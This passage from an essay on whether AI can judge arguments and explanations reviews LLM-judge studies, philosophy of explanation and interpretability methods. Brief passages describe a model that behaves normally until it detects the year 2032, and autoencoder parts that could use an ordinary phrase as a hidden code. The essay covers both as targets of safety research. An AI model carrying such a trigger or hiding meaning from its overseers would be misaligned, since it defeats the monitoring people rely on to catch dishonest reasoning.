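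The marking scale also contributed to the disputes. In 45 of them the panel passed a proof that the human had failed, and in 32 of those the human had given 4 or 5. The judges couldn't give those marks, because their instructions limited them to 0, 1, 6 and 7. Much of the disagreement was therefore about marking conventions rather than the mathematics.

Models did much worse at marking schoolwork. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 224 real exam answers by high-school students, giving them a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. The models matched the expert's mark exactly on 26% to 38% of the answers. A second person who re-marked 50 of the answers matched the expert on 82% of them and was never out by two marks or more. The best model was out by at least two marks on 26% of the answers.

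Matching an exact mark is harder than matching a pass or fail, which accounts for some of the gap between the two studies. All four models did better at marking AI-written answers than students' answers to the same problems, with Gemini 3 Pro's exact agreement rising from 38% to 68%. Mao and colleagues found that students' errors were more varied than AI errors, and that students' next steps were harder for a language model to predict. A model that marks AI-written text well may therefore be a good deal worse at judging residents' letters.

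Some of the models' errors were again about convention. Gemini 3 Pro was out by two marks or more on 64 answers. In 26 of these, the disagreement was over how many marks to deduct for a mistake, and the model often gave partial credit where the human followed the scheme strictly and gave none. But in 20, the model clearly failed at the answer judgement, because it was too lenient about a logical gap, such as a missing condition. None of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

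A judge with no reference solution has to find the errors unaided. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested this on 16 proofs from AI attempts at research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read each proof whole, and 66% when it first rewrote the proof as modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checked them one at a time. With both methods, about three-quarters of the errors it reported matched one that the referees had found.

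One of their examples, from an Olympiad problem, shows why the modules help. An early step proves that a certain set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step treats this as proof that all the set's non-zero members have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} meets the first condition and not the second. This is the same mistake as answering a claim about Calgary's growth with evidence about its size. It's easy to miss when the two steps are pages apart, so a module helps by putting them side by side.

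Finding about two-thirds of the errors is impressive for research mathematics, but a journal couldn't rely on it. Barkallah and colleagues also kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, so they may have excluded harder cases. Experts do disagree about proofs. *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas from 0.48 to 0.83 between pairs of people grading graduate exercises in graph theory. The human graders and the LLM judge differed most over proofs that were long-winded or nearly complete.

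Barkallah and colleagues ran a larger test on 100 research papers whose authors had later announced a correction. Even over eight attempts, the small model GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the announced errors. It also reported several errors per paper that no author had mentioned. Many of these must be false alarms, but the number is unknown because authors don't know about all their mistakes and can fix one without announcing it.

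### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Specialists in theoretical physics supplied 50 unpublished research calculations, along with the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. Astra at first seemed to have got several of them wrong. When the specialists checked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

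Chandra and colleagues were testing whether AI can solve problems, which is a different skill from judging arguments. But any test that scores a judge by its agreement with people has the same weakness, and a little algebra shows how bad it can get. Suppose that the human labels on some yes-or-no questions are right with probability h, that a machine is right with probability m, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

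agreement = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)

The first three rows below show the results if 90% of the labels are right and the machine's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels. In the last row, the machine has learned to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels.

| Machine | Verdicts that are right | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the labels | 90% | 82% |
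| Much better than the labels | 99% | 89.2% |
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| A copy of the labellers | 90% | 100% |

So a perfect judge scores well below a copy of the labellers. When the 99% machine disagrees with a label, the machine is right eleven times out of twelve, but the test marks it wrong all twelve times. The problem gets worse as the questions get harder and h falls. At h = 0.5, agreement is 50% however good the machine is.

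Something like this seems to have happened on MT-Bench, a popular test of LLM judges that records which of two chatbot replies human experts preferred. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on several benchmarks, including MT-Bench. GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, agreed with the human experts about equally, with kappas of 0.45 and 0.49. On JudgeBench, whose labels depend on which reply is objectively correct, they scored 0.31 and 0.88. The newer model was far better at judging correctness, but its MT-Bench score barely reflected this. This might be because human preferences are partly a matter of taste, which leaves less for a better judge to get right.

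ArgBench's answer key has at least one doubtful label. One item argues that there must be objective right and wrong, because otherwise nobody could judge the torture of babies for fun. The key classifies this as an appeal to emotion. Llama-3.3-70b classified it as a false dilemma, on the grounds that people can reject objective morality and still condemn torture. Ajjour and colleagues count this as an error and attribute it to the model's difficulty with emotional language, but the model's answer looks at least as good as theirs.

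The physicists could settle their disputes by redoing the calculation, but the baby-torture argument doesn't involve one, so someone has to reread it and take seriously the possibility that the machine was right. Rereading the disputed cases also can't reveal those where the machine and the answer key agree but are both wrong.

It is therefore hard to say how well the best current models judge ordinary arguments. METR found that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This finding is more recent than ArgBench and is some evidence that models still lag behind people, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good METR's comparison scores were.

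### Order, length and authorship

Researchers can detect some faults in an AI judge without an answer key. If the judge picks argument A when A comes first and argument B when B comes first, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

Norman and colleagues showed their judges each pair of replies in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the reply shown first was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model, which means Qwen favoured one position about 69% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no order bias, with a gap of 0.004. GPT-5.4, released a month later, had a gap of 0.083, so newer models don't always have less order bias.

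Asking the same question twice doesn't expose this bias, because a judge that always chose the first reply would be perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a strong order bias, yet both were highly consistent when Norman and colleagues repeated the test. A simple remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the verdict changes. ArgBench didn't do this, and in its pairwise comparisons Mistral-22b judged the first argument better in 89% of 3,000 cases. Ajjour and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards positive labels, but a bias towards the first argument would produce the same result.

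Studies from 2023 found that AI judges favoured longer answers, which was a serious problem at the time. Norman and colleagues found almost no such bias in the 21 judges they tested. The correlation between a reply's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, though the study used only one set of instructions.

A related weakness could matter more for redundancy. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, a paper on models' personalities, also compares how people and LLM judges rate verbosity.

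*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that LLM judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the raw length of a text, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. People presumably notice whether a long text is padded. The study also found that LLM judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. Adding more LLM judges doesn't remove a bias that they all share.

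LLM judges can also favour their own writing. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), merely labelling a text as the judge's own or as someone else's can bias the verdict. Grayzel looked for favouritism on a second set of 435 proofs, where one of the cheap judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was stricter than the human experts on every model's work. Its pass rate was 2.8 percentage points below the experts' on proofs by DeepSeek-R1, an older model from the same family, compared with 4.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.9 for OpenAI's o3. A mild preference for its own family would produce this pattern, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

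Favouritism towards AI writing in general would be harder to detect. Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 new debate speeches, and all five of their best AI judges rated these above the speeches by expert debaters. Two of the judges were Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3, which come from other companies, so a preference for their own output can't be the whole explanation. No people rated the new speeches, so we can't tell whether they were better or the judges favoured AI writing.

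*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests for two further weaknesses that should worry a town council. In one test, the wrong answer comes with invented citations and scholarly jargon. In the other, the wrong answer is professionally formatted and the correct one is in plain text. Anyone with a chatbot can now add such citations, jargon and formatting to a letter about a shopping street in seconds, whether or not they have a good argument.

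## Can the quality of an explanation be reduced to a formula?

If people could compute the quality of an explanation from agreed inputs, an evaluator would only have to do the arithmetic. Jargon and professional formatting wouldn't affect the result, and anyone could check it. Researchers who study the insides of AI models have a practical reason to want such a formula. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two studies of how a small neural network does its task. Both explanations looked valid, but they proposed contradictory mechanisms, and researchers had no agreed way to choose between them.

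### Statistical relevance

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that an explanation is an argument showing, from general laws and particular facts, that we should have expected the event. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, replied with the case of John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, so we should expect Jones to avoid it. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills explain nothing, because Jones wouldn't have become pregnant without them.

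Salmon's remedy was a test of probabilities. Within a population A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

In words, B is more common or less common among the members of A who have C than among the members of A as a whole. Suppose Jones lives in a town of 500 men and 500 women, and is the only man there who takes birth control pills. Over a year, 2 of the 200 women who take them become pregnant, compared with 60 of the 300 who don't.

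| Population | Pregnancies overall | Pregnancies among pill-takers |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 of 500 (0%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Women | 62 of 500 (12.4%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Everyone | 62 of 1,000 (6.2%) | 2 of 201 (1%) |

The pills don't explain why Jones isn't pregnant, because they make no difference among men, but they may well explain why his wife isn't, since the difference among women is large. A clerk who forgot to separate men from women would compare 6.2% with 1% and wrongly conclude that Jones's pills were relevant.

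To prevent this, Salmon requires the explainer to divide the population by every factor that changes the probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, it is doubtful that anyone can do this outside quantum physics. For example, whether a patient recovers quickly from a throat infection depends on the strain, the treatment, the immune system, general health and probably much else. A program can test any factor that someone has measured, but an unmeasured factor can make the result wrong without the calculation showing the error.

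Salmon's test also can't determine the direction of causation. A drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. Once you know the pressure, the barometer reading doesn't help you predict a storm, so the test correctly drops it from the explanation. But the probabilities could be exactly the same if falling barometers lowered the air pressure and the low pressure then caused storms. We reject that account because we know that pushing a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather, which we can't learn from the probabilities alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Salmon came to accept this, concluding in 1997 that an explanation needs both statistical relevance and a causal process connecting the factor to the outcome.

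His work did establish that the relevance judgement matters more in explanations, because irrelevant facts, he wrote, are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". If a resident adds the library's budget to a good argument for keeping the street open, the council can ignore the budget and the argument is as strong as before. If she says that takings fell because the library went over budget, ignoring the budget leaves no explanation at all.

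### Questions and contrasts

Salmon's test takes the outcome as given, but people can ask several different questions about one outcome. An explanation is an answer to a why-question, according to van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, and such a question has three parts:

- the **topic**, which is the fact in question;
- the **contrast class**, which is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind, including the topic;
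- the **relevance relation**, which fixes what kind of reason would count, such as a cause, a motive or a function.

"Why did Adam eat the apple?" might mean "Why the apple and not a pear?", in which case "Eve offered him an apple" is a good answer. It might also mean "Why did he eat it rather than refuse?", and then we need to know his motives.

One of van Fraassen's criteria is that a good answer should favour the topic over the alternatives, and we can calculate whether it does. In the earlier example of the trial closure, takings fell on the closed street in a rainy March but not on the next street. Suppose takings on each street fall in 30% of dry months and 90% of rainy ones, independently of the other street. Suppose too that closing a street in a dry month raises the chance of a fall there to 90% and doesn't affect its neighbour.

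| Question | Dry month, street open | "It rained" | "The street was closed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did takings fall and not hold up? | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.90 to 0.10 | 0.90 to 0.10 |
| Why did they fall only here and not only on the next street? | 0.21 to 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.09 | 0.63 to 0.03 |

The two answers are equally good for the first question. For the second, rain is a worthless answer because it leaves the odds even, while the closure makes a fall here 21 times as likely as a fall next door. The facts about the street are the same in both rows, so the difference comes from the question, and people who want different things from the street may well ask different questions.

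An answer can favour the topic without making it probable. Van Fraassen gives an example with a thousand possible outcomes (the figures here are slightly adjusted so that they add up to 1). Before the answer, ten outcomes, including the one that actually happens, have a probability of 9.9% each, and the other 990 share the remaining 1%. The answer lowers the actual outcome to 9% and spreads the other 91% evenly over its 999 rivals. The actual outcome is now slightly less probable, but it is about 99 times as probable as any rival, whereas before it was only as probable as nine of them. A formula that rewarded high probability would give this answer a lower score.

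He also asks how probable the answer is and how it compares with other answers. Suppose we ask why a university rejected Janet. If each department admits men and women at the same rate, but women apply more often to the departments that reject most people, then "Janet applied in history" is a better answer than "Janet is a woman" and makes that answer irrelevant, even if the university admits fewer women than men overall.

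Van Fraassen did not combine these criteria into a score, and he doubted "the value of attempting to combine all these aspects into a single-valued measurement". We already know that takings fell, so the probability that they fell is 1 whether or not we cite the rain. Every calculation of this kind therefore requires us to pretend not to know that they fell, or anything that implies it, while keeping the rest of our knowledge. Van Fraassen admitted that neither he nor the other theorists he discusses could say much about how to choose what to keep.

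Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon found a more serious problem in the relevance relation, which van Fraassen left almost unrestricted. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" under which the positions of the planets explain the time of a person's death. Van Fraassen can reply that present science doesn't recognise any such relation, which seems fair in the case of astrology. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, his account then relies mostly on accepted science to separate explanations from non-explanations. It doesn't help scientists who agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something.

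### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch proposes a criterion that seems to depend less on the audience. A good explanation, he argues, is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling its account of the facts. His best-known example is the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes when Persephone, the goddess of spring, must stay in the underworld with Hades. In a conversation about Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Naval says that you could replace Persephone with Nike and Hades with Zeus without changing what the story predicts. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis tilts by about 23 degrees relative to its orbit. Changing the angle gives the wrong height for the midday sun. The tilt also requires Australia to have summer while Greece has winter, and no one can drop that consequence and keep the theory.

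Deutsch credits hard-to-vary theories with "reach", the ability to predict things that nobody has yet observed. AI systems in 2020 were poor at this kind of extrapolation, which led Elton (2020) to investigate how Deutsch's principle relates to more formal principles in deep learning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the principle into a formula:

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

The first term measures how well the explanation E fits the data, and k(E) measures how complex E is. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise the score.

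The myth fails this test because deleting the gods leaves "it gets cold every winter", which predicts just as much in fewer words. Replacing Persephone with Nike hardly changes the score, because the fit stays the same and the complexity nearly so. "It gets cold every winter" explains nothing, yet it may also score better than the axis-tilt theory. If the data are the temperatures in one Greek village, the tilt theory needs a spinning globe, an orbit and an angle to predict what the sentence predicts in five words. The tilt theory scores better only when the data include Australian summers or the height of the sun, so the result depends on what somebody has decided the explanation should cover.

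A contributor to the online discussion *The worldview of David Deutsch* objects that a hard-to-vary explanation is just one with no redundant parts, which makes the criterion a form of Occam's razor. Arbitrary details do lengthen an explanation by an amount we can measure. Singling out one god from a thousand equally suitable ones takes about ten yes-or-no choices, and those choices don't improve any prediction. So the obvious defence, that Deutsch objects to the myth because its details are arbitrary and not because it is long, isn't very strong.

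Deutsch would probably dislike the formula. According to the same discussion, he shares Popper's view of knowledge and rejects the idea that science is about updating numbers. On that view, a person shows that an explanation is easy to vary by producing a variant that works equally well, which takes more imagination than arithmetic.

### Counting bits

A more general way to penalize arbitrary details is to prefer explanations with a shorter description length. This is the number of bits (yes-or-no choices) needed to write down both the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained in the data.

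Suppose that after the street closes, the council records for eight weeks whether each day's takings are above or below those of a year earlier. They are below on six of the eight Mondays and above on the other 50 days. The two Mondays with higher takings are the only public holidays in the period. The council's statistician and her colleagues agree on a code that uses 4 bits to pick one of 16 kinds of rule, 3 bits to name a weekday, 2 bits to give the number of exceptions, and 6 bits to identify one of the 56 dates.

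| Description | Bits for the rule | Bits for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, every day listed | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| "Down on Mondays", with two exceptions | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| "Down on Mondays that aren't holidays", if the reader has a calendar | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| The same rule, if the reader needs the holiday dates | 21 | 2 | 23 |

The holiday rule is the best explanation if the reader already knows when the holidays are. If she doesn't, the description has to include their dates, and the explanation that ignores holidays is better by two bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define description length relative to a background theory, so which explanation is best here depends on that theory.

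Description length deals with redundancy better than anything else in this section. Adding "takings fall at the start of the working week" to the Monday rule lengthens the description without removing any exceptions, so the addition is redundant. But the statistician can see this only after translating both statements into her code, and by then she has noticed that they mean nearly the same thing. The measure also takes no account of causes. Suppose Mondays are bad because the bus doesn't run. Adding the bus lengthens the description without shortening the record of takings, although the bus is what the council wants to know about. Including it would reduce the total length only if the data also covered something else that the missing bus affects, such as the number of passengers at the station.

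The statistician invented her code, and another code would give different totals. In the 1960s mathematicians found a way to make the choice matter less. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another. That amount hardly matters for large amounts of data, but it could easily be larger than the differences in complexity between six letters about a street.

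No program can compute this ideal measure. Suppose one could, and call it M. Someone could then write a second program that goes through all possible strings of bits, shortest first, applies M to each, and prints the first one whose shortest program is at least a million bits long. Such strings exist, because there are more strings of a million bits than there are programs shorter than that. But the second program consists of M and a few extra lines. If it is 100,000 bits long, it has printed a string that no program under a million bits can print. That is a contradiction, so M can't exist. (If M itself is longer than a million bits, replace the million with a bigger number.)

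In practice, you can run many programs and keep the shortest one that has printed the data so far. But a shorter one might still be running, and you can't in general know whether it will ever finish. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this limit. A similar limit applies to deciding whether one logical statement follows from others.

Computable approximations can still be useful. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity down into "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers used to measure how simple a breakdown was by counting the active features, which treats an elaborate feature and a trivial one as equal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that counting bits instead solved three known problems, including the tendency to split one sensible feature into many narrow ones.

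### Explanations that nobody reads

A network can have billions of adjustable numbers, so a full explanation of its behaviour may be far too long for anyone to read. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use such explanations anyway. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's aim of verifying that a network won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations, using a mathematical object instead of an explanation in words. If a computer can find the explanation, score it and apply it, no person has to understand it.

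ARC's proposal builds on *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2024 paper by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others. They trained a small network to pick out the largest of several numbers, then proved a lower bound on its accuracy. Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy but takes a very long time, while proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no effort. Someone who understands how the network works can skip many of the cases and still prove a good bound. The quality of the explanation can therefore be measured by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound, and an explanation that is merely plausible won't yield a valid proof.

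This method is about as close as anyone has come to scoring an explanation without judging it, but it has worked only on small networks. A proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between every pair of parts, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question, and these allowances add up until the bound is useless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe compact proofs as a gold standard, and list extending them to much larger models as an open problem. ARC thinks guarantees of this kind are unworkable for large networks.

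ARC's alternative to proof is the heuristic explanation, which assumes there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but nobody has found a pattern in the digits either, so one tenth is the best guess. If someone finds a pattern, the guess changes. On the same small network, ARC's heuristic estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

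A guess needs a different kind of score from a proof, and ARC calls its method surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both parts are measured in bits, and a lower total is better. ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each either TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The top and bottom halves of the circuit each combine all eight inputs, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

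| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally have been TRUE or FALSE, so each carries one bit of surprise. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes one bit, since it might have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates covers 15 pairs of connections and takes 15 bits to specify. It makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which reduces the total surprise by barely more than 15 bits. The last pattern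 covers seven pairs of gates and makes the bottom half the exact negation of the top half. Since "X or not X" is always true, the outputs are no longer surprising.

The same arithmetic gives an odd result for a smaller circuit of the same design, with inputs a and b:

(a AND b) OR ((NOT a) OR (NOT b))

This also always outputs TRUE, for the same reason. With only four combinations of inputs, having no explanation takes 4 bits, and noticing the final OR reduces the total to 2.66. The full explanation takes 5 bits (three for the pairs of connections, one for the pair of gates and one for the OR), so it scores worse than no explanation.

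ARC could fairly reply that little here is surprising, since 5 in every 32 random circuits of this shape always output TRUE. That is a good reply if the score is meant to measure how much coincidence an explanation removes. But someone who asks why the circuit always outputs TRUE wants to hear that one half negates the other, and that explanation is just as good for a circuit with two inputs as for one with eight.

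The number of bits also depends on what we expect by default. ARC counts one bit for noticing an OR because it treats AND and OR as equally likely. An engineer who knows that the manufacturer nearly always ends its circuits with an OR would count almost zero. For a trained network, it is much less obvious what "by chance" should mean, because training is a long search for networks that behave in a particular way. ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into the behaviour, and stopping the search for a better explanation when the two match. ARC could do this easily in the circuit example because it had built the circuit.

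More recent work in this programme judges explanations mainly by their predictions. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, the current goal is a method whose predictions about a network's outputs are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from running the network on random inputs. ARC's Jacob Hilton is most interested in failures too rare for random testing to find. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton's team has tested several methods on language models with one to four layers, far smaller than current systems. Even if these methods scale, they estimate the probability of an event that somebody has defined, and dangerous behaviour is harder to define than the output of a particular word.

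### Virtues and rubrics

If no single formula is enough, perhaps several together would be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect more than a dozen "explanatory virtues" from four traditions in the philosophy of science and give formulas for most of them. Accuracy is the probability of the known data if the explanation is true, and fruitfulness is the probability of data that nobody had when they devised it. Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation accounts for several facts together than one at a time:

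co-explanation = log [P(all the data | E) / product of P(each item | E)]

For example, suppose an explanation gives each of two shops a 50% chance of a bad week, but implies that their bad weeks always coincide. If both have a bad week, the explanation scores log₂(0.5/0.25), which is 1 bit.

These definitions are useful because researchers often use words like "simple" and "faithful" in different senses without noticing. But every formula with a P in it requires an explanation that assigns probabilities, and "it rained most of the month" doesn't assign any. In the example about the two streets, the 90% chance of a fall in a rainy month was an assumption. A council that wanted to score the explanation would have to supply that number, and two competent people could easily choose different ones.

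Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't use their formulas to compare methods of explaining networks either. They grade each method by hand as considering a virtue well, moderately or poorly. They call simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, but don't give them weights. When accuracy and simplicity conflict, they recommend looking for explanations that can't improve on one without losing some of the other. This eliminates many bad candidates but doesn't settle whether a council should prefer a rough explanation it can remember or an exact one that fills forty pages.

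A rubric replaces the formulas with questions that a person or an AI model can answer. The best recent example is *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the marking schemes that teachers use for essays. Its rubric sorts explanations into three types. A commentary states a choice and a reason for it, a justification adds evidence, and an argument also tries to persuade. The evaluator then answers yes-or-no questions about quality, such as whether the explanation is coherent, concise and appropriate, and whether any evidence is plausible. The rubric classifies an explanation as bad if any answer is "no".

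The researchers collected about 26,000 explanations by people and six language models, each defending an answer to a multiple-choice question. Two human experts applied the rubric to 920 of them and agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.88 on the detailed questions. These scores can't be compared with the much lower ones for arguments from debate portals, because Galvan-Sosa and colleagues designed their own measure, which gives partial credit for near misses. Most of the explanations were also of the same type, which makes agreement easier. GPT-4o, the best AI evaluator, scored only 0.476 on a second measure, designed to correct for the models' tendency to label nearly everything a justification.

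The models' bad explanations were nearly always bad because they weren't concise. In one case, a parent tries to get a boy called Luke to eat his dinner by mentioning starving children. A good explanation of the fallacy is that starving children have nothing to do with Luke's taste in food. A bad one is much the same, but repeats the whole dinner menu. The repetition is a fault because the reader has just seen the question, though it would help a reader who hadn't.

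The rubric allows for this. Evaluators must first settle what the task is, who the audience is and what it wants from the explanation, which is much the same information that van Fraassen's theory requires. A more serious limitation, which Galvan-Sosa and colleagues acknowledge, is that the rubric doesn't directly assess the reasoning. They kept explanations of wrong answers in the collection, and these can pass every test of form.

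### Scoring explanations of large models

Without a perfect formula, researchers who explain how large models work internally mostly score explanations by what someone can do with them. In 2023 OpenAI introduced a way to do this automatically for single neurons. One model writes a short description of what makes a neuron active, such as "names of months". A second model uses only that description to predict how active the neuron will be on each word of new text. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the neuron's real activity.

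The calculation uses no human judgement, so it can run on millions of neurons. But a high score shows only that the description works on the text someone chose for the test. A neuron that responds to months in ordinary prose might also respond to something rare and much more important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several studies in which explanations of a network seemed plausible at first but turned out to be incomplete or not to match the network at all.

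Anthropic has since trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, using natural language autoencoders. One part of an autoencoder compresses the input, and the other rebuilds the input from the compressed form alone, so the natural score is how closely the rebuilt version matches the original. When the compressed form is a passage of English, a good score shows that the passage carries a lot of information about the activity, but not that it is true as a person would read it. Two parts trained together could come to use an ordinary phrase as a code for something else, and the rebuilt version would match just as well.

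Other researchers test explanations on practical tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says his team no longer aims for near-complete understanding of networks. It now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable problems on today's models that stand in for important safety problems. These tasks give a clear score and catch explanations that sound good but aren't useful. But the score is informative only to the extent that the proxy resembles the real problem, and the team has to judge that resemblance before it has seen the real problem.

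Anthropic increasingly applies its methods to real models, and reports that plain-language accounts of their inner workings make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Researchers could score such an account by how often it helps them detect dishonest reasoning, but only on cases where someone has already established whether the reasoning was dishonest.

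## Is there an argument that no machine could make these judgements?

Every formula for the quality of an explanation needs someone to decide what goes into it. Perhaps nobody has found the right formula yet, but some philosophers and scientists argue that none exists. They say that a computer can only follow rules, and that no set of rules is enough to tell what is relevant or whether a reply succeeds. If they are right, machines will never be able to make these judgements, however much AI improves.

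### Rules for applying rules

In 1781 Immanuel Kant pointed out that someone who knows a rule still has to decide whether it applies to the case in front of them. A second rule could guide that decision, but then they would have to decide how to apply the second rule, and so on. At some point a person must see that the case fits without using another rule. Kant called this ability a "peculiar talent", which people can practise but can't learn from instructions. He thought a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them.

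Suppose the town council tells its clerk to ignore remarks that are irrelevant to closing the street. The clerk asks whether the remark about the library's budget is relevant. The council adds that past overspending matters if the new plan is expensive, so the clerk asks what counts as expensive. The council sets a limit of £100,000, which settles the question until somebody asks whether to include the cost of diverting the buses.

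Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), found a similar regress inside logic itself. His Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise won't yet accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, because he doesn't accept that Z follows. Achilles asks him to grant (C), "if A and B are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise grants it, and Achilles writes it down as another premise. But the Tortoise can still ask why anyone who accepts A, B and C should accept Z, so Achilles has to add (D), "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true", and so on. Months later the Tortoise has granted a thousand and one steps, and there are several million to come.

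The extra premises don't help, because a premise is only something to draw conclusions from. The usual lesson, given in Platonic Realms' *Carroll’s Paradox*, is that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, drew a broader lesson. He thought that learning to infer is learning to do something, and that no set of explicit precepts can sum up a human activity.

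Carroll's regress doesn't stop a computer from drawing conclusions, because a computer carries out its rules. A proof assistant given "A" and "if A then Z", and instructed to combine them, produces Z without first searching for a premise that permits the step. The regress would stop a machine that, like a book, stored its rules as text and never applied them.

Kant's regress is harder to dismiss. You can match "A" with "if A then Z" by comparing symbols exactly, but you can't decide that way whether 400 metres is too far to walk. People face the same regress, though, and somehow get past it. Kant himself thought that examples sharpen judgement, and developers train language models on examples too, adjusting billions of numbers until the model's output improves rather than writing a rule for relevance. The regress only stops a judge who must consult a rule before every decision. The trained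 model still follows rules, since every step is arithmetic, but it doesn't have to interpret them before applying them, just as a councillor doesn't have to interpret the chemistry of her own brain.

The Tortoise also demands that Achilles *force* him to accept Z, and critical rationalism has a good reply. On Miller's view, logic rules out accepting some premises while rejecting what follows from them, but it can't oblige anyone to accept anything. Nor do the rules of logic need prior justification. Miller treats them as conjectures and invites counterexamples. For example, the rule "if A then C; C; therefore A" fails because it has a counterexample. Someone who thinks the Amazon is the greatest river in every respect can agree that if it isn't the longest river, it is still the most voluminous, and that it is the most voluminous. By the rule, they should conclude that it isn't the longest,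 which they deny.

People could likewise look for counterexamples to a machine's way of judging without first proving that it has secure foundations. They would still have to recognise a counterexample, and Miller concedes that our criticisms are sometimes "misguided and even foolish".

### The frame problem

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named a technical difficulty the "frame problem". A program that plans actions needs a description of what each action changes and also of what stays the same, and the list of things that stay the same is endless. Philosophers soon applied the name to a broader problem, which Daniel Dennett introduces in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots that fail.

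The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon too, but didn't work out that the bomb would come along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of its plans before acting. R1D1 has just finished proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when its bomb goes off. The last robot, R2D1, can label consequences as irrelevant and ignore them. It is still outside the room, ignoring thousands of them, when its bomb goes off too.

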